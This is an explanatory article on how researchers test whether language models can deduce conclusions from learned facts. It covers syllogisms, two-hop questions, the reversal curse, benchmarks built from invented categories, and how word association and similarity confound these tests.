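# Deductive inference over facts a language model has learned: how it is tested and where it breaks down

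## What it means to deduce something from learned facts

A large language model is a computer program that learns many facts by being trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Deductive inference over learned facts means using some of those facts to reach a further statement that must be true if they are. People do this all the time and hardly notice. Someone who has read in one place that whales are mammals and in another that mammals breathe air can conclude that whales breathe air. Language models do this less reliably. A model may answer a question about each fact correctly and still get the conclusion wrong.

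A language model's training text might contain the sentence "gruds are abmes" in one document and "abmes are rony" in another. After training, a tester asks the model whether gruds are rony. These words come from *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the names of real categories and properties with nonsense, so that gruds are dogs, abmes are mammals and rony means warm-blooded. A model that answers correctly about real dogs may only be repeating a sentence from its training text, but the tester controls everything the model has read about gruds.

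### The syllogism and the two-hop question

Logicians call this inference a syllogism. It has two premises that share one term, the middle term, and a conclusion that joins the two terms left over:

- All gruds are abmes.
- All abmes are rony.
- So all gruds are rony.

The middle term, "abmes", appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Logic*, Aristotle required a conclusion that "results of necessity" from the premises, meaning that it could not be false while they are true. The argument's form alone guarantees this, so it holds even for creatures nobody has heard of.

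If all gruds are abmes and all abmes are rony, then all gruds are rony. But if only some gruds are abmes and some abmes are rony, it doesn't follow that any grud is rony, because the abmes that are gruds may not be the ones that are rony. Aristotle showed that a form of argument was invalid by finding an example with true premises and a false conclusion. In this case, some birds are pets and some pets are cats, but no bird is a cat. The "all" and "some" versions look much the same, so a system that only links words it has seen in neighbouring sentences would accept both.

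"Gruds are abmes" contains neither "all" nor "some". Aristotle classed such statements separately, as indefinite. In tests of language models, they generally mean "all". That reading is safe in an invented world, where the designer can make it true. It is less safe in the real world, where reading "birds fly" as "all birds fly" leads to the false conclusion that penguins fly.

Machine-learning researchers mostly study the same inference under another name. A hop is one stored fact that the model has to look up on the way to an answer, and a two-hop question needs two of them, the first supplying the subject of the second. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, use the facts "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", from which a model should be able to give the birth year of Barack's wife. Michelle is the bridge: the item that links the two facts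 and that the question leaves unnamed. They write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, so that the pattern becomes

(*h*, *r*₁, *b*) and (*b*, *r*₂, *t*) together give (*h*, *r*₁, *r*₂, *t*),

where *h* is the starting item, *b* the bridge and *t* the answer. For the gruds, *h* is "gruds", *r*₁ is "is a kind of", *b* is "abmes", *r*₂ is "has the property" and *t* is "rony". The category is the bridge, and the bridge is the logician's middle term.

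The two kinds of question are very similar but make slightly different demands on a model. "In what year was Barack's wife born?" states both relations the model has to follow. "Are gruds rony?" gives no hint that a category is involved, and a grud may belong to several, as a dog is a mammal, an animal and a living thing. However, the second question also supplies a candidate answer to check. Results from questions about spouses and birthplaces are therefore good evidence about category inferences, but category inferences still need to be tested directly.

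### Inheriting properties from a category

Psychologists who study human memory call this inference property inheritance, because a member of a category takes on the category's properties. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) gives the example of Luna. A person who knows only that Luna is a cat will also suppose that Luna can meow and has a tail. *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) describes an influential early account, proposed by Quillian in 1968, in which memory holds concepts in a tree and stores each property once, at the highest level where it applies. In this account, "has skin" is stored with *animal*, and a person retrieves it for a canary by moving from *canary* to *bird* to *animal*. Collins and Quillian tested this in 1969 by timing people, who took longer to confirm that a canary has skin than that a canary can sing, as the account predicts. When later experiments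 controlled for how familiar and typical the properties were, the difference could disappear. People also confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than that it is a bird, which is the opposite of what the account predicts.

Rogers and McClelland favour an account in which knowledge lies in the strengths of connections in a network rather than in a tree of categories. Similar things inherit each other's properties because the network represents them by similar patterns of activity. David Rumelhart added the word "sparrow" to a small network of this kind and trained it only on the statements that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing. The network then also produced "can fly" and "has feathers", because its pattern for "sparrow" had become much like those for "robin" and "canary". Language models are networks too, so a correct answer about gruds could come from two lookups in sequence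 or from a resemblance between gruds and other abmes. Lampinen and colleagues drew on this line of work for their semantic structure benchmark, which contains the invented hierarchy that includes gruds.

### How a model stores a fact and looks it up

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. It represents text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each encoded as a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists and passes them to the next, and the last layer's output is used to predict the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that govern these operations. Training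 sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers.

A language model stores its facts as numbers rather than as sentences. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, a 2026 account of factual recall, describes an idealized case in which the model reads "Michael Jordan". MLP layers first combine the two words into an internal pattern for that person, which then activates other patterns, such as *plays basketball*, through the weights that connect them. On this common view, the weights are an associative memory that links each cue to what it should retrieve. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account, developed for a one-layer transformer, in which the numbers that represent a subject already contain a blend of its attributes and the MLP picks out the relevant one. On both accounts, the model retrieves a fact only when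 given a suitable cue.

Storing facts in particular layers creates a difficulty for two-hop deduction, because a forward pass runs through the layers only once, in order. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, illustrate this with the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If the first fact is stored in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, the model reaches Lennon only after the pass has gone through the layer that links him to Ono. Likewise, the link from gruds to abmes has to be in an earlier layer than the link from abmes to rony.

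Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were scattered evenly over the layers, any two would be in the right order about half the time, and more often if the model stores some facts in several places. So if order were the only obstacle, a model should answer at least half of its two-hop questions correctly. If it gets almost none right, there must be another obstacle as well.

### In the weights or in the prompt

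A tester can also give a model a fact by writing it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before answering. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) distinguishes this from training by where the new information is stored. Information in the prompt is held in a temporary state that the model recomputes on every pass, while training writes information into the weights, where it remains after the text is gone.

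Deducing that gruds are rony works very differently depending on whether the two facts are in the prompt or in the model's weights. If both sentences are in the prompt, attention can go from "gruds" in the question to "gruds are abmes", match "abmes" with the same word in "abmes are rony", and arrive at "rony". Much of this is matching identical words, which is impossible if the facts are only in the weights. The model also learned "abmes are rony" from text where the word "abmes" was present as a cue, and that word never appears in the question. The second lookup therefore has to start from an internal state that stands for abmes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers on invented symbols and concluded that the inference fails at this second lookup, because the lower layers form this state correctly but the upper layers have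 not learned to look anything up from it.

Even a single fact in a model's weights can be hard to retrieve. Lampinen and colleagues point to models that learned "B's mother is A" in training but could not answer "Who is A's son?", a question models answer readily when the statement is in the prompt. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that the context in which a fact appears during training affects how the model retrieves it later. Whether a model "knows" something therefore depends partly on the question used to test it. By convention, researchers credit a model with a fact if it answers the direct one-hop question correctly.

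Researchers usually put chosen facts into a model's weights by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts. They could instead rely on facts from the original training, but that body of text is so large that they can rarely establish whether it also contained the conclusion. Fine-tuning on invented facts avoids this problem, but the model may not store a fact from a short period of extra training in the same way as one that appeared in thousands of ordinary documents.

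### Written steps and silent ones

A model asked whether gruds are rony might answer "yes" at once, or it might first write "Gruds are abmes. Abmes are rony." The written steps are called a chain of thought. If the model combines the facts internally and writes only the answer, the process is called latent reasoning. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes both as a two-stage process in which the model produces intermediate steps *z* from the question *x*, then an answer *a* from *x* and *z* together. The two differ in whether *z* appears as text or stays in the model's internal states.

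Writing out the steps changes the task. A model produces text one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each, and every token it writes becomes part of its input. Once the model has written the bridge, "abmes", the next pass starts from the bottom layer with that word in the input, so the order in which the layers store the two facts no longer matters. The task becomes two one-hop questions in a row. Balesni and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did well on two-hop questions about invented facts when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

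A test has to specify two independent things, whether the facts are in the model's weights or in the prompt and whether the model may write out steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with the facts in the prompt and no written steps. The problem was seven short sentences about people's birth years, and models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing. Stronger models can solve similar problems. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors on two or three hops when the prompt contained tables of all the facts needed and repeated them along with the question.

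The same work shows that a ban on written steps can be hard to enforce and its results hard to interpret. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the test supplied the opening of the answer and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions about facts in its weights rose from 17% to 31% when the prompt ended with padding, the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information about the question. The padding gives the model more positions at which to compute before it must answer. One can reasonably count that as latent reasoning, but scores with and without padding are not comparable.

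### The compositionality gap

A wrong answer to a two-hop question may only mean that the model lacked one of the facts. To set such cases aside, researchers use a measure that Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, in a study of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers both single-fact questions correctly:

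gap = 1 − (both single facts and the combined question right) ÷ (both single facts right).

The size of the gap depends on which questions one divides by. If a model has both facts right for 10 questions out of 100 and fails to combine them every time, its gap is 10% when one divides by all the questions and 100% by the formula above. The second figure describes its ability to combine the facts it has. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), which found that the gap persists in newer models, defines it as a proportion of examples but plots it using only the examples whose single facts the model had right.

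*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small test with 20 chains, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered every first-hop and second-hop question correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, a gap of 40%. With the combined questions reworded, it answered 14, and the gap fell to 30%. These are rough estimates, because with 20 questions the standard error is about eleven percentage points, and rewording alone changed the gap by ten.

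The typical mistake was to answer with the bridge. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, for instance, a model would answer "Denmark". It looks as if the model found the first fact but never used the second, although a model that ignored the word "capital" would give the same answer.

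## Building a test from invented categories, and the order of difficulty it shows

The gruds and abmes are invented categories from a benchmark by Lampinen and colleagues that tests four kinds of inference. They list these in rough order of difficulty as rephrasings, reversals, syllogisms and category holdouts. The order depends on how much the surrounding facts help the model at least as much as it depends on logical depth.

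### From real categories to nonsense words

The benchmark starts from real knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects. Each category has between one and six properties of its own, inherits others from the categories above it, and has relations to other categories. Real categories overlap in familiar ways. Dogs and cats have a great deal in common, for example, and what is true of one mammal is often true of the next. Keeping this structure means that a model's failure can't be blamed on the strangeness of the facts, as it could be with a random tree, which would have been easier to make. However, the same overlaps allow a model to guess a creature's properties from its resemblance to others.

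Lampinen and colleagues then replaced every noun, adjective and verb with a nonsense word, to rule out answers from memory. The words had four or five letters and followed the sound patterns of English. A string like "xqvtz" would break into odd tokens, so a wrong answer might reflect trouble with the spelling rather than the inference.

The next step was to produce 2,200 short, loosely Wikipedia-style articles of 4 to 20 sentences each, in varied formats. Every fact that a test question depends on appears in at least one article, and some appear in several, so a wrong answer is never due to a premise missing from the training data. The training set also includes some questions with answers, because training only on articles may make a model worse at answering questions of any kind.

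The tests are multiple choice, and each wrong option, or distractor, uses a property that is true of something else in the invented world. If the right answer is "gruds are rony", one distractor might be "gruds are zept", because the documents contain "telk are zept". Both "rony" and "zept" follow "are" in the training text, so learning which words tend to come after "are" is not enough to distinguish the right answer from the distractor.

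Scoring uses probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can compute how likely it is to continue a question *q* with an answer *a* made up of tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on:

log P(*a* | *q*) = log P(*a*₁ | *q*) + log P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) + …

The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. The model never sees the list of options, so it can't work out the answer by elimination. It also can't lose marks for refusing, rambling or choosing an unexpected phrase. But the method is also lenient in that a model that gives "rony" a probability of 2% and each distractor 1% gets full marks, although it would nearly always write something else when generating freely.

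### One item for each test

Six categories are enough to show how the four tests differ. Gruds and abmes are dogs and mammals, as before, and plims (seals) are a second kind of abmes. Telk are reptiles, snarb are fish and crelk are insects. The training text contains eight sentences, with translations that the model never sees:

- Gruds are a type of abmes.
- Gruds are drimp (furry).
- Abmes are drimp.
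- Abmes are rony (warm-blooded).
- Plims are a type of abmes.
- Telk are zept (scaly).
- Snarb are quoil (gilled).
- Crelk are vomp (six-legged).

| Test | Training sentences it depends on | Item | Right answer | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Abmes are rony | It is well known that abmes are … | rony | zept, quoil, vomp |
| Reversal | Abmes are rony | Rony creatures include … | abmes | telk, snarb, crelk |
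| Syllogism | Gruds are a type of abmes; abmes are rony | Gruds are … | rony | zept, quoil, vomp |
| Category holdout | Plims are a type of abmes; abmes are rony | Plims are … | rony | zept, quoil, vomp |

A rephrasing puts a trained fact in new words without changing its direction. It checks that the model has stored the fact at all.

A reversal tests the same fact with its terms in the opposite order. The relational words have to change too, because "all abmes are rony" doesn't imply that all rony creatures are abmes. It implies only that rony creatures include abmes, provided any abmes exist.

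In the table, the category holdout requires exactly the same step as the syllogism item, but the training data contains fewer facts about plims than about gruds. It links gruds to other abmes twice, once by naming their category and once by describing both gruds and other abmes as drimp. It contains only one sentence about plims, which gives their parent category, and the holdout tests everything that follows from that sentence. An ordinary category in the full benchmark has far more supporting facts than gruds have here.

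Guessing among four options gets 25% right on average. With 100 items, the standard error of that figure is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points, so a score needs to reach about 34% to be two standard errors above chance. A score of 30% is very weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing. Even 34% is a lenient threshold, because the calculation treats the items as independent and they aren't. A model that failed to store "abmes are rony" will tend to miss every item that depends on it, so 100 items may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

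How much the lenient scoring matters became clearer in a follow-up. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a simplified world of 350 categories, made from 50 copies of a seven-category structure. They asked the model to write out every valid answer to a question instead of comparing the probabilities of a few. Plain fine-tuning then did poorly. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the listed answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model listed):

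F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 also has a weakness, because it gives a model credit for repeating facts from the training text. In the small example, the valid completions of "gruds are …" are "drimp", which is in the training text, and "rony", which must be inferred. A model that lists only "drimp" has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it has deduced nothing. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also reported recall on the held-out answers alone.

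### The same documents in the weights and in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models of 2024, on the documents. They also gave the documents to the model without fine-tuning, by putting them in its prompt and telling it to use them. A model that can't do the inference at all should fail both ways, while one that can do it but can't apply it to facts in its weights should fail only after fine-tuning.

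The model with the documents in its prompt did somewhat better than the fine-tuned one on rephrased facts. Its advantage was much larger on reversals and syllogisms, as expected if the difficulty lies in using stored facts. The fine-tuned model still beat chance on reversals, a better result than expected from earlier work. Both models struggled on category holdouts, where having the documents in the prompt helped very little.

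The low in-context score on holdouts is puzzling, because when "plims are a type of abmes" and "abmes are rony" are both in the prompt, matching the repeated word should be enough. The way the prompts were built may explain it. On their largest datasets, the researchers included only a random eighth of the documents, because the facts overlap and long prompts confused the model. A fact that appears in many documents would still be included, but the only fact about a held-out category might be left out, and the model could not recover it by reasoning. The score is therefore weak evidence that the inference itself is hard.

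Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version of the model, scored lower on some tests, including syllogisms, when it was given the facts in context than when it was fine-tuned on them. Nonsense words also seem to make long prompts harder to use. When the researchers replaced the names in a different dataset, about fictional celebrities, with nonsense, the in-context score dropped considerably. They suspect that fine-tuning makes such words more familiar, in which case the benchmark understates how much worse plain fine-tuning is than giving the model the facts in context. The fine-tuned model improved when they added implied conclusions, written by a model, to its training text.

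### Syllogisms with the quantifiers written out

The benchmark's statements omit the word "all", but Lampinen and colleagues also built a separate set of 69 training examples with explicit quantifiers. Each example names three invented terms and gives two statements about them, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test then names two of the terms, here yomp and troff, and compares six candidate statements that relate them using "all", "some" or "no" in each direction. The right answer here is "All troff are yomp."

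Each training example states both premises side by side, so the model doesn't have to combine facts from separate documents. The set therefore tests logical form more than the ability to connect scattered knowledge. Chance accuracy is one in six, or about 17%. If the test had one item for each of the 69 examples, a score would need to reach about 26% to be two standard errors above chance.

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored at chance before training, which confirms that a model that hasn't seen the premises can only guess. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy above chance, and placing the examples in the prompt raised it much further. Some of the fine-tuned model's success may come from word association, which happens to give the right conclusion for some forms of syllogism.

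Low scores on this set are harder to interpret than low scores on the benchmark, because more than one candidate can follow from the premises. The test accepts only the strongest statement, "all troff are yomp", but if any troff exist, "some troff are yomp" and "some yomp are troff" are also true. A model could prefer one of these weaker statements and get the item wrong despite being logically correct. In the benchmark, by contrast, each distractor belongs to a different entity.

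### The reversal curse

Before the benchmark, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied reversals in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 models on one-sentence facts about fictional celebrities. Thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another thirty put the description first. Each fact came in thirty paraphrases that kept its order. A third group of thirty facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be stated in either order.

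| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. The 50% is partly due to strict marking, since a model is less likely to reproduce a long description word for word than a name. The zeros are harder to explain. To check whether the model had learned something too weakly for it to appear in its answers, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve fine-tuned models of four sizes. Enlarging the training set more than tenfold didn't help a smaller GPT-3 model.

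The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. Given the original statement and three solved examples, every size of GPT-3 reversed at least 96% of the facts, and nearly every size reached 100%.

Real facts showed a milder version of the effect. When asked for a given parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent in those pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. The 33% should be compared with 100%, because the pairs include only parents whom GPT-4 had already named. The likely cause is that people write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" far more often than they write about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, so this is weaker evidence than the results for fictional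 celebrities.

Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next words better. To predict what follows "Daphne Barrington is", it helps if the internal state for her name carries information about the film. That step doesn't reward making the film's title carry information about her, because the model doesn't have to predict her name from the title.

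Another possible explanation is that the model had never practised writing the name. In name-first training, "Daphne Barrington" always comes at the start, with no earlier text to predict it from. Lampinen and colleagues found signs of a bias towards practised names when they repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash and four options. The fine-tuned model scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose wrong names that it had practised writing after a description. Such a bias would hide any weak knowledge of the right name.

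To give the model practice writing all the names, Chaudhry and colleagues added 120 training examples in which it had to produce a name picked at random from the dataset, with no description. Plain fine-tuning still failed to reverse the facts, even when the model had sixteen attempts at each question, so lack of practice with the names can't be the whole explanation.

### What surrounding facts do for a reversal

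The fine-tuned model beats chance on reversals in the benchmark, even though reversal fails almost completely for isolated celebrities. To explain the difference, Lampinen and colleagues point to the other facts surrounding each reversed fact. Suppose training includes "birds include eagles" and the test asks what eagles are a type of. The model may be unable to reverse the sentence. But if training also includes the fact that eagles have wings, and many other sentences link wings with birds, the model can use that link to answer "bird". It has no such link to use for a celebrity who appears in only one fact.

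Isolation doesn't explain everything. The same researchers tested 100 comparisons between invented creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", by asking whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Like the celebrity facts, these stand alone. The model still did better when it read the facts than when it was fine-tuned on them, but the gap was smaller. The researchers suggest that the nonsense words may have interfered with reading. The format also differs. The question names both creatures, so the model only has to choose between "more" and "less", whereas the celebrity test requires it to favour one name over others.

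Chaudhry and colleagues formally distinguished non-strict reversals, where the model can reach the answer by chaining other facts from its training, from strict reversals, where it can only reverse the original fact. They also trained a model to reason in writing before it answered. This raised its performance on syllogisms to about that of the same model with all the documents in its prompt. It also helped with non-strict reversals, but performance on strict reversals stayed well below that level. Writing out steps gives a model more chances to follow facts in the direction it learned them, which doesn't help with a strict reversal unless the model proposes candidates one by one and checks each.

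### How firm the order is

Lampinen and colleagues rank reversals as easier than syllogisms within their benchmark, as the number of premises would suggest, since a reversal needs one fact and a syllogism needs two. But reversals are harder than syllogisms when the facts being tested have no related facts to support them.

Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, provide a useful check because they tested three models outside the Gemini family: DeepSeek 67B and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. They invented a ranking of five historical figures by chess skill and trained the models on true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, always naming each pair in the same order. The fine-tuned models got every trained statement right, but their accuracy fell to chance when the test swapped the two names.

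The models did better at comparing figures further apart in the ranking, which requires combining several trained facts, than at comparisons with swapped names. Their scores were intermediate for pairs with one or two figures between them, and higher still for the pair at the two ends of the ranking, which takes four facts to connect. That pair should have been the hardest if difficulty increased with the number of premises.

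There is good reason to doubt that the models were chaining facts at all. Han and McClelland worded the training statements so that every comparison between non-neighbours involves at least one reversal, so a model working through the chain link by link would have had to guess at some step. Something else must account for much of the success. They speculate that the players at the two ends are easier to learn. The best player wins every trained comparison, so a model could learn that this player is strong without combining any facts.

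The people in the same experiment performed much more evenly across reversals and longer comparisons than the models did. Of 72 participants, 54 learned the trained pairs well enough to be included. They averaged 90% over the whole test when the ranking placed Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and 86% when it did not. The fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73%, including the trained statements, on which they made no mistakes.

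Keeping the four kinds of inference but changing the associative cues tests more directly what the order of difficulty measures. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) did this in *Latent learning*, training small transformers from scratch on an enlarged version of the benchmark with 1,100 entities, 11,000 documents and 64 options per question. In one version, association could often lead to the answer. In the other, they chose the questions and distractors from the same branch of the hierarchy, so that the right and wrong answers had similar associations.

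In the six-category example, the distractors for gruds come from reptiles, fish and insects, so a model with only a vague sense that gruds belong with words like "abmes" and "drimp" could choose "rony" without using either premise. If the distractors were properties of other abmes, that vague sense would no longer be enough, but a model that had deduced that gruds are rony would still choose "rony". The small transformers did fairly well even on held-out inferences such as reversals when the cues were strong, but their scores dropped when the cues were weaker.

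A category holdout item that needs only two premises has the same logical form as a syllogism item, so extra depth can't explain why those holdouts are harder. They differ because the designers removed the other information about the category. The drop in performance therefore suggests that models answer many syllogism items at least partly by using that information.

But other things change along with the cues. The model gets less practice with the name of a category that appears in only one fact, so it may store even that fact poorly. The holdout test also covers everything that follows from that fact, including items that take more steps or run in the opposite direction. Chaudhry and colleagues separated questions about the held-out category from questions to which it is the answer. Their model could answer the first kind by reasoning in writing. The second kind is more like a reversal,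 because the model has read only "plims are a type of abmes" and has to produce "plims" when asked what abmes include.

Rumelhart's sparrow was also a category holdout, and his network passed the test, so a neural network can make this inference even when facts about an individual category are missing. However, his network was far smaller than a language model and learned from bare statements with clearly separated parts, whereas Gemini had to extract them from articles.

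To isolate the effect of cues in a language model, one would have to give held-out and ordinary categories the same number of training sentences, fill the held-out ones with facts that don't help, and ask the same two-premise questions about both. Until someone does that, the ranking of holdouts below syllogisms remains a rough order, as Lampinen and colleagues called it. It also comes from a single family of models, trained on words that mean nothing outside the test. Han and McClelland's results show the same trouble with reversals in other families, but their ranking doesn't include categories, so it can't show where property inheritance belongs.

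## Telling deduction from word association, resemblance and prior belief

A model that answers "rony" when asked about gruds may not have used the two facts that prove it. It may have learned only which words tend to occur together, or it may give the answer it would give for similar creatures. If the question is about real animals, it may accept the conclusion because it was already believable. All three methods give the right answer on many items, so to distinguish them from deduction, a test also needs items where they give the wrong answer.

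### Word association

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association explains some of their fine-tuned model's success on syllogisms with written-out quantifiers. Suppose the training text contains "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z". The first sentence makes Y more likely after X, and the second makes Z more likely after Y. If the model's internal state for X comes to resemble its state for Y, X will also make Z more likely. The model then gives a high probability to the valid conclusion "All X include Z" without deducing it from the premises.

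The same reliance on word association gives the wrong answer when "some" replaces "all". "Some troff are glon" and "some glon are yomp" link the three words just as before, so a model relying on association would tend to accept "some troff are yomp". That doesn't follow, just as "some birds are pets" and "some pets are cats" don't imply that some birds are cats.

Even when both premises say "all", a shared word doesn't make an argument valid. "All gruds are abmes" and "all plims are abmes" don't imply that gruds are plims, and here gruds are dogs and plims are seals. A test made up only of valid arguments can't detect a model that links terms because they share a word. It also needs invalid arguments built from the same kinds of sentences, which a model relying on association will accept about as readily as the valid ones.

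Multiple-choice tests of categories can use distractors for the same purpose. Lampinen and colleagues took the wrong options from the same branch of the hierarchy. They argue that a trained model generally applies a stored fact only when the task cues it, explicitly or by association. If so, association is an ordinary part of recalling facts, and it becomes a shortcut when it leads to an answer the model would have given whether or not the premises supported it.

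### Resemblance between animals

Misra and colleagues designed COMPS to rule out, one at a time, superficial ways of getting the right answer. It contains 49,280 pairs of sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model is right if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after "robin" than after "penguin". For each property, they chose one wrong concept at random and three for their similarity to the right one. For example, they compared the zebra with a bat, a horse, a deer and a giraffe for the property "has striped patterns".

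The 22 models tested did well when the alternative was an unrelated concept, but much worse when it was a similar one. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J had the best score against similar concepts, 76%, which was only slightly above the worst model's 71% against random ones. GPT-J chose correctly against all four alternatives for only 53% of the pairs of concept and property, though guessing would get about 6%. A model can therefore seem to have learned which things have a property when it has learned only roughly what kind of thing has it.

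Misra and colleagues tested inheritance with a made-up creature, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." The prompt gives the wug's category, but the model must have learned in training that robins can fly. The models averaged 69% on these items and 67% on the plain sentences about animals, so inheritance appeared no harder than recalling the property.

Average accuracy fell to 47%, about the same as guessing, when the text included a second creature. Both versions of the text said that the wug was a robin and the dax a penguin, but the correct one concluded that the wug can fly and the wrong one that the dax can. Since both mention robins and penguins, the model has to keep track of which creature is which. The average was 59% when the sentence about the dax came first. When that sentence came between the one about the wug and the conclusion, GPT-J scored as much as 26 points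 below chance, because it tended to assign the property to the creature mentioned last. The largest GPT-3 model also scored below chance on a smaller set of these items.

Some of the correct answers could not have come from inheritance. When a model wrongly ranked "a penguin can fly" above "a robin can fly", it still got the matching wug item right 41% of the time. Misra and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only items where the model got the underlying fact right, and the distractor still lowered accuracy. These models are several years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but adding a distracting creature remains a useful control.

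### Category membership against similarity

Resemblance also affects how people extend properties. If every bird has a property, then robins and penguins both have it. But Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that penguins are birds.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because the property is invented, the model can't answer from what it knows about robins. They paired each of 44 broad categories with its members and an equal number of outsiders, half of them similar to the category and half not. An outsider can be more similar to a category than a member is.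 On a scale based on people's choices of the odd one out among three things, a bee is closer to the category of birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered according to category membership 79% to 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were also more likely to say "yes" when the two categories were similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 on the odd-one-out scale. Similarity mostly affected how confident the models were in their answers. On average, they still mostly favoured "yes" for members, even dissimilar ones, and "no" for non-members, except that Llama 3 8B leaned towards "yes" for similar non-members on that scale.

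Rodriguez and colleagues also looked for the part of the model's internal state that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. They used a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal state with one from a different input to see whether the answer changes. Inserting a state from a question about birds and robins into a question about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes". On a balanced set of questions, the swaps had the expected effect 80% to 85% of the time. This fell to between 63% and 67% on a set containing only members that were unlike their category and non-members that resembled it. The part of the state that represented membership therefore also represented similarity. The drop was only about three to five points when they measured similarity from word senses instead, so its size depends on the measure of similarity.

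A model that is less confident about penguins isn't necessarily making a logical mistake, because "birds are daxable", like "birds fly", need not mean all birds. To test deduction, the question would have to say that all birds are daxable. It would then be an error for the model to doubt that penguins are.

### An invented family tree

Rodriguez and colleagues invented the property but had to use real animals, such as robins, and nobody knows exactly what the models' training data contained about them. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented both the property and the animals. They used Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families whose developers have released the training data and partly trained versions. They resumed training from the partly trained versions on ordinary text, with sentences about the invented creatures making up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

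Eight creatures sit at the ends of a tree that splits in two three times. Each branching point has two properties, which every creature below it inherits. Each creature therefore inherits six properties. It shares all six with its sibling, four with the next two creatures and two with the remaining four. The training text contains only sentences that give a creature a property, such as "hodger gruffres branely". It never names a category or states that one exists.

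One creature, the bisder, also had a property of its own: "bisder chubbles bragely". The training text never said this of its sibling, the ruper. Each of the six more distant creatures had an extra property too. If the model groups creatures by what they share, it should find the bisder's property more likely for the ruper than the properties of the other six. Sobotka and colleagues measured this with the induction advantage:

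advantage = log P(sibling's property | ruper) − average of log P(distant creature's property | ruper).

They averaged the result over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which were not in the training text. An advantage of zero means the sibling's property is no more likely than a typical distant one, and an advantage of 1 means it is about 2.7 times as likely. To keep the comparison fair, the competing phrases used the same verb and their endings had the same number of tokens, as in "ruper chubbles bragely" and "ruper chubbles rourly".

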